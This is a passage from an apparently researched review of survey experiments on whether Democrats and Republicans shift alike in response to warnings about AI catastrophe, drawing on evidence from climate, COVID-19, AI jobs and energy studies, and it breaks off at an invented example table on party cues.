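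Having time to think did not clearly change how people judged arguments for the consensus. Bago and colleagues suspected that people had already heard those arguments and formed opinions of them. In a further survey of 4,733 people, arguments for the consensus were more familiar, and thinking had the largest effect on how people judged the least familiar arguments.

These results weaken the case for one version of motivated reasoning, in which people use careful thought to defend their party. Party still had some influence on how people judged the arguments, although the effect was only borderline significant in one study. Party may also have shaped people's climate beliefs long before the experiment. Bago and colleagues measured whether people agreed with the arguments, not whether the arguments changed their views on climate change.

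### Tables about COVID-19

Maguire and colleagues applied Kahan's test to COVID-19, a danger that had become partisan within months. They recruited 1,500 Americans in the last week of October 2020, just before the presidential election, and compared the 1,114 who were Democrats or Republicans. Everyone read one table about skin cream and one about COVID-19. The COVID-19 table gave invented results on face masks, lockdowns, a vaccine's side effects, or hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump had promoted as a treatment. As in Kahan's experiment, half of the participants saw each table with the columns reversed.

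Maguire and colleagues expected Republicans to read the tables more accurately when the data showed that masks increased infections, and Democrats to do so when the data showed that masks reduced them. They made similar predictions for the other three subjects. None of the predictions came true. Democrats and Republicans read the tables equally well whichever conclusion was correct, and numerical ability did not change this.

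But people did not read the tables neutrally. One table, which the researchers chose because it was not political, compared how often patients with COVID-19 and patients with influenza had a dry cough. When the figures showed that a dry cough was more common with COVID-19, 84% of participants answered correctly, but only 9% did when the figures showed the opposite. Most people seem to have given the answer they expected instead of working it out.

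Maguire and colleagues conclude that prior beliefs and a lack of careful thought affected the answers more than party loyalty did, but they did not measure those beliefs. If Democrats and Republicans had held very different beliefs about masks, reliance on prior beliefs should have produced a gap between the parties. The absence of a gap suggests either that the parties' beliefs about these questions were closer than their leaders' statements implied, or that beliefs about masks had less influence than beliefs about a dry cough. The result also concerns only how people read a table, not whether they would have changed their minds about wearing a mask.

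### If AI risk becomes a partisan issue

Climate change and COVID-19 suggest that a party divide over AI could make Democrats and Republicans respond less alike to warnings, even if party loyalty never distorts how people reason. Under Bayes' rule, the same warning moves a belief near 50% much further than one near zero. If Democrats came to think an AI catastrophe was about 50% likely, while most Republicans thought it very unlikely, a warning that both parties considered equally strong evidence would move Democrats further.

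Sceptical Republicans would probably also rate the warning as less convincing. The climate experiments suggest that asking them to think about it more carefully would not help, and could make them more confident in rejecting it. Warnings would need to change the underlying belief, which would probably take more than one message. The many-country experiment suggests that effects among sceptics are more likely to be small than large, but there is little evidence that warnings regularly make them more sceptical.

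Researchers will find it easier to separate the effects of party and prior belief while the two are only weakly correlated. They can ask people how dangerous they think AI is before showing them a warning, then compare Democrats and Republicans who gave similar answers. If almost every Republican eventually doubts the danger and almost every Democrat accepts it, too few members of the two parties will give similar answers to make that comparison.

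## Experiments that show people arguments about AI catastrophe

Researchers have tested warnings about AI catastrophe on samples ranging from 89 people to several thousand, and on average the warnings raise concern a little. The published accounts don't report separate effects for Democrats and Republicans, so the evidence on whether the two parties respond alike is indirect.

### How far warnings move people on average

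The best evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with news headlines. They used Prolific to recruit 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in the United Kingdom in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts on existential risk, immediate harms and benefits would differ in content but not in style.

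Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" an existential harm. Those who had read the existential headlines gave ratings 0.28 points higher than the control group's in February and 0.25 points higher in June. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so a few significant results would be likely by chance, but both differences remained significant after they corrected for that.

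The result was weaker when people answered on a scale from 1 to 10. The rise of 0.31 points is about 3% of that scale's range, whereas 0.25 points is about 6% of the five-point scale's range. The p-value for the 0.31-point rise was 0.04 before the correction and 0.25 after it.

The wording of the question is also a problem because it might mix up how likely a harm is with how much it would matter. Hoes and Gilardi realised this after the first experiment and later asked about likelihood and impact separately, but the regression results they discuss for those two questions concern immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Their firmest finding is therefore that the headlines made AI seem more capable of causing an existential disaster. It is less clear how far readers came to expect one. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants considered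 more likely throughout.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a smaller survey from 2024, in which about 500 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered. Each then read one of eleven short arguments and gave a second estimate. The first estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. The second estimate was higher for 20% of people, lower for 15% and unchanged for 65%. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

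About 100 people moved up and 75 moved down, which is weak evidence of persuasion. If everyone who moved had been equally likely to go either way, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about 6% of the time. AI Impacts, a research group, calls the survey "small and scrappy" and did not analyse it carefully.

The gap between the average and the median shows that a minority gave very high estimates. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a more recent poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues.

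### What an average can reveal about the parties

Hoes and Gilardi do not report effects separately by party or ideology. But they balanced their samples for ideology, so there were enough conservatives to affect the average. If half of the June participants were liberals and half were conservatives, and the conservatives moved 0.05 points against the headlines, the liberals must have moved 0.55 points towards them to produce the average of 0.25. That is possible, but it would be a very large effect for five headlines. The average is therefore modest evidence for the weak form of the parallel hypothesis.

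The average shift of 0.25 points is hardly any evidence that liberals and conservatives moved by similar amounts. The average would be the same if liberals had moved by 0.35 points and conservatives by 0.15, or the other way round.

Hoes and Gilardi have put their data in a public archive, so other researchers could calculate the effects by ideology if the files record it. However, they could detect only a large difference between liberals and conservatives. The average effect of 0.31 on the ten-point scale, with a p-value of 0.04, implies a standard error of about 0.15. With equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, the difference between their effects would have twice that standard error, about 0.30. Researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.85 points, nearly three times the average effect.

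The five-point scale gives a more precise comparison. Hoes and Gilardi report both p-values as 0.00, meaning below 0.005, so the standard errors were at most 0.10 in February and 0.09 in June. Combining the two experiments would give at least an 80% chance of detecting a 0.37-point difference in how far liberals and conservatives moved, such as 0.45 points for liberals and 0.08 for conservatives. A reanalysis could therefore show that one side barely responded, but it could easily miss one side moving one and a half times as far as the other.

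Any difference would also need careful interpretation, because the headlines imitated a newspaper that many conservatives distrust.

### How the questions shape the answers

AI Impacts collected estimates through a text box, a slider and a set of buttons for ranges such as 5–25%. People's estimates changed more in both directions with the slider, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. Some of what looks like persuasion is therefore imprecise answering. With buttons, people gave lower estimates before they had read anything, perhaps because the options "<1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

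Answer buttons that cover ranges could also make equal shifts look unequal. Suppose a warning raises everyone's estimate by five percentage points. A Democrat who goes from 22% to 27% has to choose a new button, but a Republican who goes from 12% to 17% stays within 5–25%, so the survey would record a change only for the Democrat.

In the first round of the survey, with 40 people, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Afterwards, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same, which looked like backlash. If the arguments had no effect, a split this lopsided would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, and estimates then went up overall. People were not randomly assigned to the rounds, but the comparison suggests a non-partisan explanation for apparent backlash. Someone who already knows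 the counterarguments might recall them while reading and end up less worried.

AI Impacts also included a control argument, which presented the prospect of AI helping to produce music as a threat to humanity. It ranked third from last among the eleven arguments at raising people's estimates, but participants found it the third most compelling. One participant rated a different argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. Ratings of an argument are evidently a poor guide to whether it changes beliefs about AI, as they were in the experiments on capital punishment.

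Asking people how much their views have changed is no more reliable. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts about catastrophic risks and then asked whether it had affected their concern. Although they spent only about three minutes on the survey, 79% said they were more concerned, almost four times the share who raised their estimate in the AI Impacts survey.

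Better texts are unlikely to account for most of this gap. Wilson asked participants to judge how much their own concern had changed, the same method that produced apparent polarization in the 1979 capital punishment experiment. They could choose among three levels of increased concern but only one of decreased concern. Twenty participants were Wilson's friends and relatives, and the other 80 were recruited through Prolific. Wilson, who argues for building a mass movement on AI safety, did not include a control group that read nothing and did not compare Democrats with Republicans.

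Even a clear question can measure different things in different parties. Some researchers ask whether people agree with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59% of the public agreed and 26% disagreed. Among those who disagreed, the most common reason was that other priorities were more important (36%), and climate change came up especially often.

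Someone can believe that AI might cause extinction and still reject the statement because climate change seems more urgent. If such people are mostly Democrats, a warning could raise belief in the danger equally in both parties but raise agreement with the statement less among Democrats. If an experiment measured only agreement, researchers could mistake this difference in priorities for a difference in how people treated the evidence.

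### How much people have already heard

People who have heard an argument before may move less than newcomers, whatever their party. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) found this pattern at a public event at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would cause human extinction. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

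Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The table shows the change by what people said they had previously heard or read about the subject, leaving out one person who had heard nothing.

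| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among self-described experts reflects just two people, but the general pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Familiarity was not significantly related to people's estimates before the event, so different starting points on the percentage scale do not explain why the groups moved differently. The most likely explanation is that the arguments were newer to some people than to others. However, Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, so some people who were impressed by the arguments may have concluded that they had known little before.

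Republicans and Democrats could respond differently without any partisan motive if one party is less familiar with AI risk. Suppose an argument moves people new to the topic by 12 points and well-informed people by 3, whatever their party. If 60% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats are new to the topic, and the rest are well informed, Republicans will move by 8.4 points on average and Democrats by 6.6. A researcher who had not asked about familiarity might attribute the difference to party.

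The event is weak evidence about Americans in general. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on extinction, and its average estimate beforehand was about twice the average in the AI Impacts survey. There was no control group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree after an hour with the speaker, even though they answered anonymously. Another 40 people answered only beforehand, and some of them may have left unconvinced. Kestin and Soares did not ask about party, and Soares was assessing the effect of his own talk.

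Even under these favourable conditions, the change was modest. If the average were one person's belief, a rise from 50.5% to 56.9% would correspond to a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, and the rise in the AI Impacts survey to a ratio of about 1.07. With a ratio of 1.07, a Democrat who started at 40% would move by 1.6 points and a Republican who started at 10% would move by 0.6. Few surveys could detect either shift or the difference between them.

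### Which arguments appeal to which voters

Some messages about AI catastrophe may suit one party better than the other. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared 18 short messages on six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each respondent judged 15 sets of four randomly chosen messages, picking the most and least compelling in each set. The researchers wanted to find out what would make people act, for example by signing a petition.

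Existential risk had the lowest average score of the six themes. It came last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which has studied how to mobilise the public on AI risk.

Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which Trippenbach and colleagues attribute to a concern with security. Warnings that AI could help someone kill very many people are also catastrophe arguments, so the low score for existential risk does not apply to all such arguments. If the result holds up, the two parties could respond alike to catastrophe arguments on average but find different ones convincing, and an experiment with only one text would miss that difference.

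But the method cannot show whether either group was persuaded. People had to choose a best and a worst message from every set, so a message could come last and still change many minds. The scores are also relative, so they cannot be used to compare the size of effects between groups. Suppose messages about jobs, weapons and extinction would raise Harris voters' willingness to act by 10, 6 and 4 points, and Trump voters' by 5, 3 and 2. Both groups would rank the messages in the same order, although each message moved Harris voters twice as far. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group and did not measure attitudes before and after people saw the messages. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence for their psychological explanations of why extinction messages fail.

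The AI Impacts survey is more informative about belief, but its ranking of the arguments is very uncertain because it split 500 people among eleven of them. The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of hand, such as change happening too fast or people having access to catastrophic tools. Arguments about AI systems as dangerous new agents came next.

The argument from expert opinion did worst. A reader who commented on the results plausibly suggested that this was because the text gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction. The average participant had started at 24%, so someone who moved towards the experts' number would become less worried. In Wilson's study, by contrast, 80% of those who read about experts' concerns said they had become more concerned, but Wilson did not ask anyone for a probability.

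Appeals to authority may also divide the parties more than other arguments do. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from technology leaders convinced liberals more than conservatives in focus groups. So even if the parties respond differently to the 2023 extinction statement, which relies almost entirely on its signatories' authority, they might not respond differently to a text that explains how a catastrophe could happen.

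### Experiments on related questions

Some organisations have run randomised tests about AI and reported the results by party, but these tests measured outcomes other than belief in catastrophe. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has publicly opposed federal limits on state AI laws. Each respondent was told about a hypothetical candidate with a randomly chosen party and AI policy, and said whether the policy made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate.

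Trump and Harris voters both favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who wanted to limit state regulation of AI or approve power plants for data centres faster. Voters in both parties therefore reward some of the same positions, but these results do not show how either group would respond to an argument about extinction.

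Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) draws on experiments with more than 1,000 political videos. That is far more messages than anyone has tested on AI catastrophe, but the experiments measured support for Democrats, and the AI material was about jobs. A Republican who became much more worried about AI but no more favourable to Democrats would show no change on that measure.

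An older experiment warned people about human extinction, but measured their support for AI rather than their worry about it. In 2021, Brewer and Wilson and their co-authors showed some people in a nationally representative sample a sentence about AI's contribution to social progress, and others a sentence about its dangers, which warned that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 55% among those who read the warning, 59% among those who read about social progress and 58% among those who read neither. Worry could have changed by more or less than the three-point fall in support, because people can take a danger more seriously and still want the technology.

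Polls also cannot show whether Democrats and Republicans respond alike to arguments about AI catastrophe. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, describes partisan differences in its June 2026 survey as negligible, but Democrats and Republicans who agree today could still respond differently to a new warning.

### Which studies can test parallel movement

Researchers could run a direct test with existing methods. They would ask Democrats and Republicans to estimate the probability of catastrophe and say how much they had heard about the subject, then randomly assign them a text to read. The control group should also read something about AI. Hoes and Gilardi's control group saw no headlines, so part of the effect they found could come from reading about AI at all. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) provides a model, in which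 AI experts read either one of three warnings about technology or a magazine article about AI that avoided existential risk.

Such a test would have to be large. If answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.25, a rise of 0.25 points is an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Detecting that one party moved one and a half times as far as the other would take about 20,000 people, split equally between the parties. Asking the outcome question beforehand as well could reduce this to about 7,000 if the earlier and later answers correlated at 0.8. If one party moved twice as far, about 2,500 people would be enough with the same earlier question and correlation.

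The table shows how close the existing studies come.

| Study | Participants | Message | Outcome | Can it test parallel movement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 in three experiments, including 9,300 Americans | Headlines on existential risk, immediate harms or benefits | Ratings of AI's capability, likelihood and impact | Not from the published averages. A reanalysis by ideology might detect a large difference. |
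| AI Impacts | About 570 Americans in four rounds | One of eleven short arguments | Probability of extinction or disempowerment, before and after | No. It gives no party results and is too small. |
| Wilson | 100 Americans | One of four texts on catastrophe | People's own reports of how they had changed | No. It has no untreated control group or party results. |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a Harvard event | Talk, discussion and audience questions | Probability of extinction or disempowerment, before and after | No. It has no control group or party question, and the audience chose to attend. |
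| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | 18 messages on six themes | Choice of most and least compelling message | No. It compares preferences between messages, including by 2024 vote, but not changes in belief. |
| Brewer and Wilson | National sample | One sentence on AI's benefits or its dangers | Support for developing, funding or banning AI | Not for belief in catastrophe, which it did not measure. |
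| Toscano and Stone | Almost 6,200 Americans | A candidate's party and AI policy | Willingness to vote for the candidate | No. It compares voters by party, but not their response to a catastrophe argument. |
| Blue Rose Research | Viewers of more than 1,000 videos | Political videos, some about AI and jobs | Support for Democrats | No. It measured neither belief in catastrophe nor concern about AI. |

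## Experiments with other information about AI risks

Researchers have also randomly assigned people to read about AI's effects on jobs, energy use and everyday life. These experiments are larger than most of the catastrophe studies, and in one, researchers compared how the left and the right responded. They measured support for policies as well as beliefs about AI. A Republican could accept that AI is dangerous and still oppose a federal regulator, so the parties might respond alike in their beliefs but differently in their support for policies.

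### Speeches about AI and jobs

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran a preregistered survey experiment with 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in the weeks before the 2024 US presidential election. Some participants read nothing. The others read one of three short speeches by a fictional politician and had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. In the pessimistic speech, the politician predicted fewer jobs and lower wages, with the benefits going to "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic speech, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI. The third speech combined the two.

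The politician had no party, and when Battiston and colleagues asked participants whether the survey was politically slanted, 84% said no. The rest were evenly divided on which way it leaned. The speeches therefore probably didn't contain a strong party cue.

The table shows how the 3,979 Americans responded, in percentage points compared with those who read nothing.

| Outcome | Pessimistic speech | Optimistic speech |
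|---|---|---|
| Want politicians to intervene on AI and automation | +6.3 | −5.7 |
| Give job losses as a reason | +11.5 | −3.3 |
| Support a tax on robots | +3.4 | −1.1 |
| Support regulating or breaking up technology companies | +3.0 | +2.5 |
| Support redistribution | +3.6 | +1.3 |
| Support education and training | +5.3 | +5.9 |
| Support tax credits for innovation | 0.0 | +4.5 |

The two speeches moved Americans in opposite directions on whether politicians should intervene, but both slightly raised support for regulating or breaking up technology companies, and by almost the same amount. Neither increase is statistically significant on its own, though the pattern was similar across the three countries. Reading about AI may make people a little more favourable to regulation, whatever the text says. If researchers had compared only the pessimistic speech with no speech, they would have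 attributed the whole increase to the warning.

Battiston and colleagues found no significant differences in response by political ideology, measured by where people placed themselves on a left-right scale. They show these comparisons in graphs but don't give separate figures for the left and right in the text. Across the three countries, the pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points. If about two fifths of participants were on each side, the standard errors imply that the experiment could reliably detect only left-right differences of about 7 points or more. A shift of 9 points on the left and 4 on the right could easily have gone undetected. Among Americans alone, the difference between Democratic and Republican voters would have to be about 13 points to be reliably detected.

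The result is better evidence against backlash. If the right had not moved, the left would have had to move about 13 points to produce the average shift, and Battiston and colleagues would probably have noticed a gap that large.

They also compared participants by their prior views. Before reading a speech, participants described in their own words how AI and automation were affecting jobs, and a language model classified 37% of the answers as pessimistic and 11% as optimistic. The pessimistic speech made people more likely to mention job losses, but mainly those who had started out optimistic. The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among people who had started out pessimistic. In the many-country climate experiment, by contrast, the messages had little effect on sceptics. The results may differ partly because people who were already worried about jobs had less room to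 become more worried.

Battiston and colleagues interviewed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no remaining differences in policy preferences between the groups. The pessimistic speech had made people more likely to want politicians to act, but not significantly more willing to sign a petition about AI.

### AI's use of energy

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans on Prolific either no text or a paragraph about AI and the environment. The positive version said AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% when combined with other measures. The negative version said adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity each year as Ireland. Brodeur and colleagues attributed each version to scientific research for some readers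 and to a news article for others.

Participants then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group averaged 8.5. The positive text raised ratings by 20.5 points and the negative text lowered them by 29.4. The source made little difference, since the negative text lowered ratings by 28 points when it cited a scientist and by 30 when it cited the news.

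Brodeur and colleagues first asked readers what effect on the environment the text described, and then what they themselves believed. Readers of the negative version gave an average answer below −70 for the text but only about −20 for their own belief, so they were not simply repeating what they had read.

The negative text had a much smaller effect on support for regulation (roughly 0.1 standard deviations) than on belief (roughly 0.5). Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies rose by 5.4 points on a scale of the same length. This increase was significant in the one-sided test that Brodeur and colleagues had planned, but it narrowly missed significance in the usual two-sided test (p = 0.053).

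Brodeur and colleagues report no effects by party or ideology. They say they collected data on political ideology but do not list it among their measured variables, and they left their planned comparisons between groups of respondents for future work. Party results would be especially useful because Americans already divide by party over climate change. A Democrat and a Republican might both conclude that AI uses a lot of electricity, but only the Democrat might consider this a reason for new rules.

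### News articles about benefits and risks

For an experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025, researchers wrote two mock news articles of just over 400 words each. One described how AI could improve jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life. The other described the dangers of AI in the same areas, such as students no longer learning to write. About 3,000 Americans took part in May 2024. The control group read only a short definition of AI.

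The article on risks lowered people's expectations of AI's impact in these five areas by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, and the article on benefits raised them by 0.40. Both effects are large. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, the 2021 experiment that included a one-sentence warning about the end of humanity, the text had only modest effects and pictures of menacing film robots had none. A full article gives people more reasons to change their minds than a sentence does.

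The researchers also asked how important it was for the federal government to regulate AI's development. The article on risks raised the average answer by 0.21 points, about a quarter of its effect on expectations, and the article on benefits did not lower it. The article on risks also raised agreement that scientists should understand all the problems AI might cause before releasing more applications, by 0.31 points. Because that statement does not mention the government, it might appeal more to people who distrust regulation, but the researchers do not report effects by party, so their results cannot show whether it did.

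The design may have exaggerated the effects. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they could not apply this rule to the control group. The control group ended up with 1,330 people, compared with 829 and 877 in the two groups given articles. If patient readers view AI differently from impatient ones, part of the measured difference comes from removing the impatient readers rather than from the articles.

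### Forecasts of when AI will replace workers

In *Future Shock or Future Shrug*, Menon and Zhang (2025) told some of their 2,440 American participants that AI capable of replacing workers would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave the others no date. Taken together, the forecasts made people more concerned about unemployment caused by technology but did not change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or spending on retraining.

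Forecasts with earlier dates did not generally cause more concern. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the forecast for 2060 significantly increased worry about losing jobs, perhaps because people found it more credible. If one party is more sceptical of short timelines, a warning's date could make the parties respond to it differently.

### Why support for policy moves less than belief

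The table compares the effects of each negative message on beliefs and on policy preferences in the same experiment. The figures for Battiston and colleagues cover all three countries.

| Experiment | Effect on belief or concern | Effect on policy preferences | Results by politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battiston and colleagues | +12.1 percentage points giving job losses as a reason for their view | +6.7 percentage points wanting politicians to intervene | No significant difference by ideology |
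| Brodeur and colleagues | −29.4 on a scale from −100 to 100 | +5.4 on the same scale | None reported |
| *Science Communication* experiment | −0.80 on a seven-point scale | +0.21 on a seven-point scale | None reported |
| Menon and Zhang | More concern about unemployment | No significant change | None in the published summary |

Policy preferences changed less than beliefs in all four experiments. This comparison is least certain in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, because participants who had just read about job losses may have mentioned them without having become more worried.

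One explanation is that many people already wanted regulation. In the control groups, 64% of Battiston and colleagues' participants wanted politicians to intervene, and average support for regulation in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment was 42 on the scale from −100 to 100. Besides the size of the problem, people also consider what a policy would cost, whether it would work and whether they trust the government to run it. A paragraph about electricity use doesn't cover any of this.

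Policy preferences can change more when the message is closely related to the policy. Brodeur and colleagues' positive text was about saving energy in buildings. It raised support for government subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling systems by 15.4 points, almost as much as it raised belief that AI would help the environment. A warning that explains how a particular safety rule would prevent a catastrophe might therefore raise support for that rule more than a general warning would.

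### Could the parties agree on the danger and split over regulation?

*Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Pew Research Center, 2025) found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, but that the parties differed widely in how much they trusted the United States to regulate it. A warning that worries both parties equally may therefore raise support for regulation more in the party that trusts the regulator more, and which party that is could depend on who is in government.

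None of these experiments provides a direct test, which would require each party's shift in both perceived risk and support for regulation. A small experiment could also miss a difference between the parties. Suppose a text has the same average effects as Brodeur and colleagues' negative text, about 0.5 standard deviations on belief and 0.1 on support for regulation, and moves Democrats twice as far as Republicans on both. With equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, half of them in a control group, researchers would need about 1,100 people to detect the party difference in belief and about 28,000 to detect the one in support for regulation. An experiment with 2,000 people would probably show that the parties differed on belief but not on regulation, even though Democrats moved twice as far on both.

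If researchers found that Republicans became equally worried but less favourable to regulation, that would not establish solution aversion, because these Republicans would not be doubting the danger. They might value free markets more, or expect regulation to fail.

The pessimistic speech in Battiston and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a test of solution aversion, because it combined a danger with a promise to protect workers, traditionally a cause of the left. If dislike of that remedy had made right-wing participants reject the whole speech, they should have moved much less than left-wing participants. The two groups did not differ significantly, which is evidence against strong solution aversion. However, everyone who read about the danger also read the same promise, and no version offered a market solution instead, so Battiston and colleagues could not separate responses to the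 danger from responses to the promise.

Solution aversion also requires people to dislike the remedy, and the right may not strongly oppose regulating AI. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents chose between regulatory proposals with randomly varied features. The researchers expected left-leaning respondents to prefer government regulation over company self-regulation more strongly than right-leaning respondents, but the differences were modest. Respondents who considered AI unpredictable preferred safety-oriented regulation more than those who considered it predictable. That fits the view that perceived danger increases support for regulation, although the researchers did not randomly assign views of AI.

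A survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians suggests a sharper political divide. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues asked who would win and lose economically from AI. Dolan (2026) reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that the answers aligned with people's political preferences and predicted which policies they supported. Those who saw AI as a threat favoured measures to delay or stop job losses, while optimists preferred help for workers to adapt, such as retraining. The survey cannot show how either group would respond to new information, but it suggests that support for "regulation" is too broad an outcome measure, because two equally worried people may want different policies.

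### How much carries over to catastrophe arguments

Job losses are a much more familiar idea than human extinction. In Battiston and colleagues' control group, 66% of people already expected AI to reduce employment, whereas half of the participants in the AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 11% or less. A speech about jobs mostly reinforces what people suspect, but an argument about catastrophe has to persuade them of something many consider unlikely. Democrats and Republicans could therefore respond alike to the speech but differently to the argument, especially if one party finds extinction much less plausible than the other does.

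The remedies also differ. Job losses raise questions about taxes, wages and redistribution, on which the left and right have long-established positions. Proposals to prevent a catastrophe, such as safety tests for the most powerful models, have a shorter political history. A speech that promised to protect workers produced no clear left-right divide, and this therefore gives mild support to the view that catastrophe warnings would not divide people either.

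Opinions about different AI risks also seem to be connected. Brodeur and colleagues' negative text covered only electricity and emissions, yet it lowered people's ratings of AI's likely effect on humanity by 10.5 points (7.7 without statistical adjustments). But someone can expect AI to be bad for humanity without expecting it to end humanity, and Hoes and Gilardi found that people think about existential and immediate risks separately.

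If catastrophe arguments also move policy preferences less than beliefs, it will be very difficult to compare how the parties' policy preferences respond. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines raised belief that AI could cause an existential disaster by roughly 0.2 standard deviations. If such headlines raised support for regulation by a fifth as much, the same ratio as in the energy experiment, researchers would need about 176,000 people to detect that one party had moved twice as far as the other. They could reduce this number by also asking about policy before people read the headlines, or by using longer and more persuasive texts.

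The results on left and right also come from a time when politicians rarely discussed AI. Battiston and colleagues found that AI and automation took up very little of party leaders' Facebook posts or the main parties' election programmes in the three countries. Participants therefore had few cues about which side should welcome the pessimistic speech.

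## Experiments that vary the messenger or reveal a party's position

Coppock's hypothesis covers arguments but not party cues, which can move Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions. Researchers study the effects of party cues and messengers by randomly varying who endorses a position or delivers a message.

### Endorsements and information during the pandemic

Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Endorsements vs. information*, tested both cues and information about COVID-19 in ten experiments with 85,191 American survey respondents between 2020 and 2022. In October 2020, before vaccines were available, they asked people how likely they would be to get one and told some of them that a particular person had endorsed it.

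An endorsement by Donald Trump, then in his first term as president, lowered the share of people willing to be vaccinated by 9 percentage points on average. It made Democrats less willing and strong Republicans more willing. An endorsement by Anthony Fauci, a senior government scientist, raised the share by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties. When people read that both men had endorsed the vaccine, willingness no longer fell on average, and the parties no longer responded differently.

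Official advice affected Democrats and Republicans more evenly. In June 2021, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was recommending indoor masks only for unvaccinated people. Telling respondents this raised support for that policy by 6 points. The estimated effects on strong Democrats and strong Republicans differed by only about 0.6 points, with a standard error of about 1.8. In 2022, a message about an expected winter surge and the benefits of boosters raised people's intention to get a booster by more than 8 points, again with no significant difference by party.

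Baxter-King and colleagues also used equivalence tests, which ruled out a party difference of five points or more in response to the advice on masks. That is a wide margin for an effect of 6 points, because one party could have moved 8 points and the other 4. The researchers could rule out a difference of ten points in only three of their five information experiments. They asked about party at the end of the survey, so reading Trump's name could have influenced who called themselves a Republican.

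Party cues do not always divide people by party. In spring 2021, endorsements by Joe Biden and Barack Obama each lowered unvaccinated people's willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine by about 10 points, with no clear difference between parties. Baxter-King and colleagues suggest that the Democrats in this group may have had weak ties to their party.

### How an argument and a cue combine

An invented example shows how an argument can move both parties in the same direction while a cue about a leader's position moves them apart. Suppose some people read an argument for an AI safety rule, some learn that Trump opposes the rule, some receive both messages and some receive neither. The table shows the share of each party that supports the rule.

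| Message | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Argument only | 65% | 55% | 10 points |
| Trump's position only | 64% | 40% | 24 points |
| Both | 69% | 45% | 24 points |

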